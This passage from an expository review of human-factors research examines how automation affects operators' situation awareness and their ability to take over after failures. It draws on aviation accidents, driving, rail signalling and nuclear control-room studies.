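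Van den Eijkel describes a fatal accident in which the pilots had to interpret commands that the autopilot had been giving. In January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 was climbing out of Jakarta in a gentle right turn when the left engine's thrust lever began to move back. The right engine stayed at climb power, and the uneven thrust slowly rolled the aircraft to the left. The autopilot turned the control wheel fully to the right to counter the roll. The crew noticed nothing until an alarm warned them about the bank angle. Because the wheel was turned to the right, they seem to have concluded that the aircraft was banking too far to the right. The pilot turned the wheel fully left, which rolled the aircraft onto its back, and everyone on board died. A pilot who had been turning the wheel further right by hand to keep the aircraft level would have been much less likely to misinterpret the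 wheel's position.

### Drivers in, on and out of the loop

In Merat and colleagues' terms, a driver who monitors without steering is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of it. People often cite accidents with automated cars as evidence about drivers on the loop when the drivers involved were out of it. In 2018, for example, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, report that the driver was busy with her phone and did not know that anyone was crossing. Because she was not watching the road, the case is not evidence of whether drivers who keep watching understand the road less well than drivers who steer.

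Avetisyan and colleagues hold that even drivers who keep watching become passive information processors, who perceive the traffic but understand it less well. They cite a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people chose routes on a screen without steering. In their own study of how a car should explain its behavior, they showed 340 people videos of automated driving online, and stopped each video to ask what was in front of the car, why it mattered and what might happen next. Nobody drove, so the study can't show how steering would have affected the answers. They also cite a 2017 study by Clark and colleagues, in which drivers who took over successfully in an unexpected situation had better situation awareness than those who did not. This supports the value of awareness, but doesn't show that drivers lost it because they stopped steering.

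The experiments with pilots suggest that whether steering helps a driver notice a hazard will depend on the hazard. Suppose a front tire is slowly losing air and pulling the car to the left. A driver who is steering has to hold the wheel a little further to the right every minute, and will probably start to wonder why. If the car steers itself, it makes the same correction, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may notice nothing until the system disengages. A pedestrian stepping off the curb doesn't change how the car responds to the wheel, so steering gives the driver no extra evidence of the pedestrian, though it might still help by keeping the driver's eyes on the road.

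Ephrath and Curry's result is also less encouraging for automated driving than it may seem. Their pilots were flying a difficult approach by instruments, so handing part of it to the autopilot freed a lot of attention. Holding a lane on a familiar road takes an experienced driver very little attention, so automating it would probably free less, and the driver might well give that attention to a phone.

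### The sense of agency

People who control something usually feel that they are causing what happens, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Some researchers think that losing this feeling contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes a 2012 flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which people had to avoid another aircraft. As the level of automation increased, the system first chose the new heading, then also entered it, and finally carried out the whole maneuver. The more the system did, the less people felt that they had avoided the collision themselves.

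Ueda and colleagues found that people lose the feeling of control much less easily when they keep moving a joystick. In two experiments with thirty people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the center of a moving bar, without knowing that a computer was correcting their errors. At 90 percent automation, for example, a participant who was really 100 pixels off target saw the cursor only 10 pixels off. After each trial, participants rated how much they had felt in control.

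With 33 percent automation, participants felt more in control than with no help. At 80, 85 and 90 percent, their ratings were not reliably different from those for full manual control. They felt less in control only at 95 percent and above, even though they thought they were performing better than ever. Ueda and colleagues explain this by the comparison between predicted and actual results that also reveals a failure in a tracking task. People predict what their movement will do, and feel in control if the result is close enough to the prediction. Good performance adds to the feeling, until the cursor's behavior differs too obviously from what their hand is doing.

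Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small share of control may be enough to preserve their sense of agency, but it would not necessarily preserve their understanding. At 90 percent automation, the participants felt about as much in control as ever although the computer was removing nine-tenths of their error, so their sense of agency was a poor guide to what the system was doing. Their own tracking, before the computer's corrections, also got worse as the automation increased, and they had no way to see this.

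Such heavy correction would probably make a failure harder to detect, too. If a fault in the joystick doubled a participant's real error from 100 pixels to 200, the error on the screen would grow only from 10 pixels to 20. Participants who felt fully in control might be among the last to notice. Ueda and colleagues did not measure comprehension, but they could by changing how the joystick worked partway through a trial, as Wickens and Kessel did, and asking participants what had changed.

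## Which parts of a task keep the operator's understanding intact

The computer in Ueda and colleagues' experiments took over part of every joystick movement, but designers more often divide a job by function, giving some steps to the computer and others to the person. Kaber and Endsley distinguish four functions. Monitoring is scanning displays to find out the system's state, generating is working out ways to reach a goal, selecting is choosing one of them, and implementing is carrying it out. When a reactor overheats, for example, the operator reads the temperature (monitoring), thinks of adding coolant or cutting the feed (generating), chooses one (selecting), and turns a valve (implementing).

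Experiments only partly support the idea that a designer can automate implementing with little loss of comprehension but should leave generating and selecting to the person. The idea follows if people understand a system because they use information about it. An operator can turn a valve on someone else's instructions without knowing why, but can hardly weigh more coolant against less feed without thinking about how the reaction is going. In one of the best-known experiments, however, people understood the task better when the computer did the selecting.

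### Ten levels and four stages

Endsley and Kaber assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, and chose ten combinations as levels of automation:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
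| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

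In batch processing, the person queues a series of actions and the computer carries them out. In a rigid system, the computer lists the options and the person has to pick one. "Supervisory control" is the name of only one level here, although people also supervise at several others.

Higher levels generally involve the person less, but not in every part of the task. From level 6 to level 7, the person loses any part in generating options but regains sole control of the choice. From level 3 to level 4, the person gets back some of the implementing.

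In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing automation into four stages: collecting information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In air traffic control, a system might highlight certain aircraft, predict that two of them will come too close, recommend a turn, or send the instruction to the pilot. A system has a higher "degree of automation" if it takes over later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

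### A task with too many targets

Kaber and Endsley tested the ten levels on thirty students. Boxes of different colors and sizes moved at different speeds toward a deadline at the center of a screen. The students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the deadline. They got no credit for partly eliminating a box, and there were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

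Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

| What Kaber and Endsley measured | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes worked on while the automation was running | Levels 2 and 3 | Level 1, and levels 4, 5, 6 and 8 |
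| Boxes that reached the deadline | Levels 7 and 8 (fewest) | Level 1 (most) |
| Recovery after a failure | Levels at which the person helped to implement | Levels 3 and 8 |
| Comprehension | Levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 | All the others, including level 1 |

People got the most done when they planned and chose for themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone, perhaps because they had to read the computer's suggestions and think of their own. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, the fuller account of the experiment, adds that workload was lower when the computer chose the option.

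Kaber and Endsley attribute the slow recoveries at levels 3 and 8 to queuing. An operator lining up the next several boxes is thinking ahead and may not notice that the computer has just stopped.

In this experiment, people at level 8 understood the task relatively well but recovered badly when they suddenly had to eliminate boxes by hand. They knew which boxes mattered and which were nearly finished, but this didn't help them enough. If poor comprehension were the main cause of poor takeovers, they should have taken over well. Recovery seems to have depended more on whether people had been doing the implementing.

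The experiment was small for so many levels of automation. Thirty students completed two awareness trials each, which gives about six trials per level if Kaber and Endsley spread the sixty evenly. The comparison between levels with and without computer selection is more trustworthy than the result for any single level because it combines data from several levels.

### Why awareness rose when the computer chose

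In Kaber and Endsley's explanation, students who had to monitor, plan and choose had little time left to take in the boxes. When the computer took over the choice, they had time to see which boxes had priority and how far along each one was, which is what the comprehension questions were about.

This explanation fits level 10 less well, because the students had no part in the task there and no need to know the priorities. They may have kept track of the simulation because the experimenters stopped it every few minutes to question them. Expecting questions about the boxes would have given the students a reason to study them that an operator on a quiet night shift lacks, and the students had nothing else to do during the experiment.

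A second experiment by Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley, published in 2000, had the opposite result for awareness. People worked with a simulated telerobot, a robot controlled from a distance. As the level of automation rose, routine performance improved somewhat and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over after a failure. This is much closer to what Endsley and Kiris had found with route problems.

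Endsley later explained these mixed results in terms of competing tasks. Automation frees attention, and awareness can rise as long as people give that attention to the automated task. The benefit disappears once something else needs their attention. On this view, automation makes awareness more variable and more dependent on how hard people try and what else is going on.

That is probably true of workplaces, but it doesn't explain the differences between the experiments well. Awareness fell in both the route problems and the telerobot experiment, though each involved only a single task. In a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley that included a second task, awareness rose slightly with automation. The air traffic controllers who monitored busy traffic had little to distract them except the experimenters' phone calls, and they still lost track of the aircraft.

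A better explanation is that leaving the choice to a computer helps people understand the task when two conditions hold. Doing the task manually must leave them too little time to understand it, and they must have a reason to use the time they gain for that purpose. The boxes met both conditions. Route problems did not meet the first, because anyone had time to compare three roads. The busy traffic met the first but not the second, because the monitors could not use what they learned. This explanation was fitted to the results afterward, but researchers could test it by slowing the boxes down. If lack of time was the problem, people choosing for themselves should then understand the task at least as well as people who leave the choice to the computer.

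Choosing a box may also take less thought than choosing a road. A student who always picks the box nearest the deadline barely processes the rest of the screen, so taking that choice away would only slightly reduce the student's understanding.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used ranks. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by their results, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference in results was statistically significant. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

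| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route problems (Endsley and Kiris) | Not included | −0.84 | −0.84 | 0 |
| Boxes (Endsley and Kaber) | +0.64 | +0.03 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| Telerobot (Kaber, Onal and Endsley) | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 | −0.78 |
| Average of all experiments with data | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.29 | −0.24 |

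On average, more automation went with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure, and lower awareness. Workload also tended to fall, though the result was borderline. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

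These figures measure how consistently the results go in the same direction, not how large the effects are. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high degrees of automation, and people recover significantly more slowly only in the high condition. Tau for performance is −0.82 whether the delay is one second or one minute. With only two conditions, any significant difference gives +1 or −1. A real difference that a small experiment fails to detect counts as zero.

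Ranking by degree can also hide an effect that depends on one function. In the experiment with the boxes, recovery was poor at levels 3 and 8, and Kaber and Endsley could identify why. Those levels are far apart in the ranking, so tau was close to zero. Onnasch and colleagues note that two systems can't be meaningfully ranked when one automates an earlier stage more and the other automates a later stage more. They believed that none of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison, but levels 6 and 7 seem to, because level 7 gives the computer more of the generating and less of the selecting.

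At least one entry in the meta-analysis looks doubtful. It shows workload rising with automation in the box experiment, but Endsley and Kaber reported lower workload when the computer selected, which it did mostly at the highest levels of automation. If someone reversed that ranking by mistake, correcting it would change the average for workload from −0.24 to −0.38.

The result for awareness gives the weakest support to the idea that automation harms understanding. Of the eleven experiments with data on it, five found lower awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher awareness. Onnasch and colleagues also defined awareness broadly. Besides direct questions such as SAGAT, they counted errors, such as following the automation's wrong advice or failing to act when it missed something, as signs that people had not realized the automation was mistaken. But someone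 may follow wrong advice out of complacency, because they trusted the system and didn't check it. An average that combines these errors with answers to questions is therefore weak evidence about comprehension.

### The boundary between analysis and choice

Onnasch and colleagues also looked separately at six experiments in which some conditions automated only the collection and analysis of information, while others also automated the choice of action. The trade-off was much sharper in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions helps people stay aware of the situation through the generation effect, and concluded that operators who may have to take over should keep some role in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

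This result fits a theory of active processing, which would expect the damage to occur there. But only two of the six experiments had data on performance after a failure, with values of −0.82 and −1. Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Onnasch carried out both, and Manzey and Onnasch also worked on the meta-analysis. In one of the two, the degree of automation made no significant difference to awareness, although performance after a failure got worse. The figure of −0.90 is therefore a reason to test the boundary in other laboratories and other tasks, but it doesn't establish that lost understanding caused the slow recoveries.

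In a series of studies that continued until 2006, Kaber and colleagues automated different stages of a simulated air traffic control task. They used adaptive automation, which switches on and off during the work. People adapted to it better when it collected information or carried out actions than when it took over the more cognitive stages. This fits the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues propose, except that automating actions lies on the far side of it and seems to have done little harm.

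However, poorer adaptation does not necessarily mean poorer understanding. When automation that was making decisions switches off, the operator has to reconstruct partly completed decisions, whereas an operator taking over from automation that was moving aircraft symbols or entering commands may have nothing to reconstruct. The first operator could adapt less well even if both understood the traffic equally well just before the automation switched off.

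### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. They grouped these four with their own experiment on nuclear operators, and most of the correlations across the five are zero.

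The zeros from this method are weak evidence that trained people are immune, though. One of the experiments had six participants and another had three per condition, so they had little chance of detecting anything but a huge effect.

In the slides for their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) list their studies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which began in 1997 and covered subjects such as trust, automated procedures and teamwork. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies, they had found the standard models of little use in predicting how crews would perform.

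*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested whether more automation reduces workload but worsens situation awareness and the handling of failures. Eight licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator ran test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. During the tests, a valve failed to close. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or worsen their handling of the failure, and their situation awareness rose. The effect on awareness was large: the degree of automation accounted for about 30 percent of the variation once other sources were set aside.

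Wickens and colleagues object that this was a valve failure, not an automation failure. The procedure system kept working correctly, and a computer that helps people manage faults might well help them manage this one. Skraaning and Jamieson reply in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that defining automation failure so narrowly leaves out important real events, citing three aviation cases. Automation often works as designed while something it depends on, such as a sensor, goes wrong.

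Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. A plant manager wants to know whether crews with automated procedures will still notice a stuck valve, and the experiment is directly relevant to that. But the trade-off concerns what happens when people lose the help they rely on. These crews never had to finish a procedure without the computer, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done.

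The measure of awareness is a more serious problem. After each scenario, the crews judged how important various plant measurements had been. Wickens and colleagues argue that an experienced operator could answer partly from general knowledge of the plant. In the reactor example, a good operator who was asked whether the coolant valve's position matters when the temperature is steady would say yes, even without having noticed that the valve had moved from 40 to 90 percent. And because the crews answered after the scenario, a crew that was confused for ten minutes and then worked out the problem would give the same answers as a crew that had understood it all along.

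General knowledge can't easily explain why the scores rose with automation, since the same crews worked at every degree of automation. Something about the automated procedures helped them see which measurements mattered. The crews could have understood more, or the procedure system could have just drawn their attention to those measurements. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that researchers have no properly validated measure of awareness for process control. That is fair, but it leaves their own finding as uncertain as the ones they criticize.

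The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight. Controllers who watched busy traffic had not noticed their loss of awareness, so people's ratings of their own awareness can be wrong in either direction. Still, experienced operators may sense a weakness that four scenarios with similar valve failures would not expose.

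Wickens and colleagues also note that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that eight crews may be too few to detect a difference in handling failures. They conclude, it seems rightly, that whether the trade-off applies to complex workplaces is still an open question. The nuclear experiment counts against a simple rule that more automation means less awareness, but it does not show that experts can take over from a highly automated system as well as from a less automated one.

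### Levels as a guide for designers

Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that levels of automation don't describe real systems well enough to guide their design. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels. Several airlines abandoned this approach after some experience, because pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in ways that can't be ranked in a single order. For example, automating the throttle while steering manually is neither a higher nor a lower level than automating the steering while controlling the throttle manually. Jamieson also describes a meeting of petroleum engineers at which a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody did.

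In 2018, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich criticized levels of automation for specifying who performs each function but not how people and machines depend on each other while performing them. They would have the designer go through the task step by step and ask what each party needs to be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. For the reactor, the operator would need to see how much cooling the computer has left, know what it will do when the valve is fully open, and be able to tell it to cut the feed instead.

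Two reactors could be at the same level of automation and differ in all three respects. Their operators would have the same share of the work but quite different chances of understanding it, so an experiment that compares levels also compares the displays and controls that happen to come with them. This is a good criticism of levels, but it doesn't show that operators understand more in systems designed by the alternative method. Showing that would take a separate experiment.

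The nominal level of automation can also differ from how people use the system. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often end up automating it by accident. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the computer is in effect doing the selecting, even though the table of levels lists that as the person's task.

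Kaber, who helped devise the ten levels, accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he defends levels as handy and as the best researchers can offer designers, and wants to make them more detailed. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help if the concept is at fault. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns.

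Levels of automation are still useful for setting up an experiment, because they define exactly which functions the person has lost. But researchers run into trouble when they add the functions up into a single degree of automation and expect understanding to fall as it rises. In the experiment with the boxes, taking selection away from the person had a different effect from taking implementation away, and one number can't represent both effects.

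### The automation conundrum

In a 2017 review of automation research, Endsley described what she called the automation conundrum. As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable, its operators become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over when the automation fails.

Her human-autonomy system oversight model traces how this happens. Situation awareness is at its center, because a person has to understand the situation in order to oversee the system and intervene. Three groups of influences lead to it:

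- How designers divide the work affects the person's engagement and workload. This includes the level of automation, whether control passes back and forth during the task, and how detailed the person's instructions to the machine have to be.
- The reliability of the automation affects trust, and trust, along with competing tasks, affects how much attention the person gives it.
- The interface affects how easily the person can find out what the automation is doing and learn how it works.

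Engagement has roughly the same role in this model as active processing had in Endsley and Kiris's explanation of the route problems. But the model also includes trust, attention and the display, so not every loss of awareness has to be attributed to passive processing. The model is also consistent with the results of the task with the boxes, where automation reduced both the students' part in the task and a workload that had been too heavy. Doing less of the task tends to lower awareness and relief from overload tends to raise it, so the result depends on which effect is stronger.

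That flexibility makes the model hard to refute. A researcher can attribute a fall in awareness to lower engagement, and a rise to relief from workload that outweighed the loss of engagement. To make a prediction, researchers would need to measure engagement independently of the awareness scores, and by more than how much of the task the person performs.

### When a slow recovery is worth the risk

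More reliable automation makes failures rarer but harder to handle, so poorer recovery alone does not make automation a bad choice. Slides published by the National Academies list a lower degree of automation as one remedy for out-of-the-loop problems, but one that reduces the benefits of automation as well as the harm from failures. A designer therefore has to weigh the lost benefits against the reduced harm.

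Suppose a chemical plant changes over from one product to another many times a year. The computer already analyzes the state of the plant, and the owners are considering letting it also choose the settings. All the numbers here are invented. The change would save g = 2 minutes per changeover. The automation fails in a proportion p of changeovers, and an operator who no longer chooses the settings takes d extra minutes to recover. Each extra minute costs as much as c = 100 minutes of routine work, because the plant is spoiling product. The average net gain per changeover, in routine minutes, is

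g − p × d × c

| Failure rate (p) | Extra recovery time (d) | Routine gain | Expected extra cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 30 minutes | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 30 minutes | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 120 minutes | 2 | 4 | −2 |

When the automation fails one time in 500, the operator should keep choosing the settings. If engineers make it six times as reliable and nothing else changes, the computer should choose them. The break-even point is one failure in 1,500. In the last row, operators who almost never see a failure take two hours longer to recover, instead of half an hour longer, and the improvement in reliability no longer justifies letting the computer choose.

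The answer depends heavily on d, the number that is hardest to get from the research. A designer can learn from tau that recovery tends to get worse, but not by how many minutes. The calculation also treats a thousand small losses as equal to one large one, which nobody running a nuclear plant or an airline would accept. It also leaves out why recovery is slow, which anyone trying to shorten it needs to know. Operators who are out of practice need time at the controls, while operators who have lost track of what the plant is doing might recover faster if they had a reason to keep thinking about it.

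## How operators monitor automation at work

Supervisors at work can usually step in before the machine makes a mistake, unlike the air traffic controllers who monitored traffic in Willems and Truitt's experiment. They can also set up their own displays and decide when to watch closely. If they use that freedom to keep predicting and deciding, laboratory results will overstate how much understanding they lose.

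### Rail signallers who sit up and sit back

Railway signallers choose each train's route and the order in which trains pass through junctions. On parts of the British network, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) does most of this, using the timetable and rules for deciding which late train goes first. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next. A signaller who wants a different route has to anticipate the problem, then either set the route before ARS does or block ARS from setting routes on that stretch of track.

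Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 experienced signallers in 24 sessions at four control centers. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and every five seconds the observer recorded what the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or reading | 22% | 4% | 66% |
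| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

In trial observations, the team noticed five grades of monitoring. At one extreme, a signaller sat up with a hand on the trackerball and stared at one spot, waiting for the right moment to intervene. At the other, he leaned back with his hands behind his head, and the observer couldn't tell whether he was looking at the screens. Five grades were too many to record live, so the team reduced them to two, "active" when the signaller sat up and "passive" when he sat back. On average, signallers spent 21 percent of their time monitoring actively, in stretches of about 13 seconds, and 27 percent monitoring passively, in stretches of about 27 seconds.

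Signallers tended to sit up between interventions and sit back around quiet periods. Balfe and colleagues propose that signallers process information actively when they think a decision may be coming and relax when they don't. This contradicts the passive-processing explanation, which suggests that automation leaves people stuck in an inferior way of thinking. Signallers often intervened after a spell of sitting back, so they must have been taking in some information while sitting back.

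Posture is weak evidence of how someone is thinking, though. A signaller has to use the trackerball or keyboard to intervene, so he would probably sit up to do it however hard he was thinking. A signaller leaning back may be working out which of two late trains will reach a junction first. The observer didn't ask the signallers about the traffic, so the study can't show whether they understood it less well when they sat back.

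Signallers at the same workstation behaved very differently even though they handled nearly the same trains. At one workstation, quiet time averaged 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Balfe and colleagues conclude that the amount of monitoring depends more on the individual than on the job. But one signaller who worked at the same workstation on two trouble-free days intervened far more on one of them, so an individual's habits may not be very stable.

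The signallers also filled in a questionnaire about ARS, and those who intervened least were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The team compared answers to 19 statements between signallers with high and low levels of three activities, 57 comparisons in all. Nine were statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance, so the differences are probably not all due to chance. But the signallers were rating their own understanding, and such ratings were a poor guide to actual understanding among air traffic controllers. As a group, the signallers were less sure why the system made its decisions than what it was doing.

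### Signalling with more and less automation

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that signallers adjust their monitoring to the situation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation* (2015), had six signallers from a London control center work the same half hour of simulated traffic three times, once setting every route by hand, once using preset routes that trains followed unless the signaller changed them, and once supervising ARS. Halfway through, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

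| Average | By hand | Preset routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure (1–9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure (1–9) | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent sitting back, per 15 minutes | 22 s | 236 s | 365 s |

The signallers had the least work and performed most consistently with ARS. But its performance advantage over preset routes, the simpler system, was not statistically reliable, and two of the six signallers did better with preset routes.

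Signallers hardly ever sat back when they set every route by hand. With ARS, they sat back about 40 percent of the time on average, but much less after the platform closed, when they sat up about as much as in the other conditions. This is better evidence than the field observations because the same people were handling the same trains and changed their behavior when the job became more demanding. But they had been told about the closure, and they may still miss a problem that nobody announces.

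Signallers' use of a safety device is better evidence of their thinking than their posture is. A "reminder" is an electronic marker that stops anyone, including ARS, from setting a route over a piece of track. The signallers had to protect the closed platform in all three conditions, but they spent about 14 seconds in every fifteen minutes on reminders when supervising ARS, compared with two or three seconds in the other conditions. Balfe and colleagues explain that signallers use reminders to control ARS. To block an unwanted route in time, a signaller has to predict that ARS is about to set it. The signallers were therefore processing information actively while ARS did most of the work, at least where they expected it to go wrong.

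Workload roughly doubled when the platform closed under ARS, a steeper rise than in the other conditions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that some of the increase came from catching up with the traffic. They did not measure situation awareness, because they had no validated test for signalling, so the experiment can't show how much catching up the signallers had to do.

### Nuclear operators who create their own monitoring tasks

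*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant* (2000), by Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth and colleagues, reports a field study of operators at two plants with different control rooms. The study found that the background was busy even under normal conditions, and that the hard part was picking out the changes that mattered from many that did not. Roth explains in *'Finishing the Interface Design'* that the study set out to check the common assumption that running a plant under normal conditions is much like a vigilance task, in which someone waits through long quiet periods for a rare signal.

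To make monitoring easier, the operators had developed ways to highlight important information, reduce meaningless changes on the displays, and create information that the control room didn't otherwise provide. Suppose the operator in the reactor example expects a new batch to push the coolant valve from 40 percent open to about 60. She could set a temporary alarm at 65 percent. The computer still controls the valve, so her involvement hasn't changed, but she has made a prediction and will be alerted if the valve opens further than she expected.

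A follow-up, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, covered a newer plant with more automation and more computer displays. Researchers observed eleven operators for about 88 hours. Here too the operators managed their own work, in this case by keeping their workload manageable. Computer-based control rooms also seemed to require them to know more about the interface itself, because an operator has to know where to find a reading before making it stand out.

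These studies are good evidence that monitoring at work can involve a lot of thought, but they do not show how much the operators gained from it. Nobody compared the understanding of operators who set themselves such tasks with that of operators who just watched. Operators also base these tasks on the problems they expect, so an alarm on the coolant valve does not help if the problem is in a pump that the operator had no reason to suspect.

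### What pilots look at and think about

Airline pilots have to monitor both the aircraft and the automation that flies it. The automation works in modes, such as climbing at a set speed or holding an altitude, and it can change modes by itself. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the automation's settings, and they often missed automatic mode changes.

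The pilots sometimes looked at the display of a new mode without working out what it would make the aircraft do. This is close to what Endsley and Kiris meant by passive processing. But the pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of the modes, and pilots who don't know what a mode does can't work out its consequences even if they try.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler interrupted eighteen airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With a higher level of automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50 to 27 percent, while broader thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29 to 56 percent. The remaining thoughts, about a fifth at either level, were unrelated to the flight, so the extra automation does not seem to have made the pilots' minds wander more.

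How well the flight was going made more difference. Unrelated thoughts made up 21 percent of all thoughts when everything was going to plan, and only 7 percent when the pilots were having trouble. It makes sense to relax when a flight is going well, but a flight also appears to be going well when the autopilot is masking a failure.

### China Airlines Flight 006

The 747 that fell toward the Pacific was China Airlines Flight 006, from Taipei to Los Angeles, on February 19, 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) that the crew noticed the engine trouble early, but that the captain did not realize how much the autopilot was doing to keep the aircraft level. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, and Kaber and Endsley instead describe the crew as unaware of the developing problem.

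The aircraft was cruising at 41,000 feet when it hit turbulence. The automatic throttle reduced power on all four engines and then increased it. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed near idle and stopped producing thrust about ninety seconds later. The flight engineer and the captain saw that its gauges weren't responding.

With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not use it. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, by up to about 23 degrees.

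| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centered | Level | All engines at reduced power |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | Fourth engine has failed to speed up |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | Fourth engine has stopped producing thrust |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 3° left | Autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level | Aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
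| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | Captain has switched off altitude hold |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | Captain disconnects the autopilot |

For nearly three minutes, the main instruments showed an aircraft that was losing speed but otherwise flying normally. Its altitude stayed the same, its wings were almost level, and its heading changed by only about four degrees. Apart from the airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit that the aircraft was going out of control was the wheel. The captain did not have his hands on it and did not regularly check it.

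After 10:13:58, the autopilot no longer masked the problem. The attitude indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is banked and sits right next to the airspeed indicator, showed a steepening bank to the right for 52 seconds, but the captain was watching the airspeed. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud. The captain and first officer thought their attitude indicators had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon again. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

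The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor his instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The flight had lasted almost ten hours and it was after two in the morning in Taipei, so the NTSB also considered boredom and fatigue. It concluded that they did not explain the captain's performance, because he had been alert to the situation as it developed.

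The captain was also using information to decide and act, so he was not a passive monitor in the usual sense. He ordered an engine restart, told the first officer to request a lower altitude, and tried two ways of recovering speed. But nearly all the information he used was about airspeed.

### What engagement and feedback could have changed

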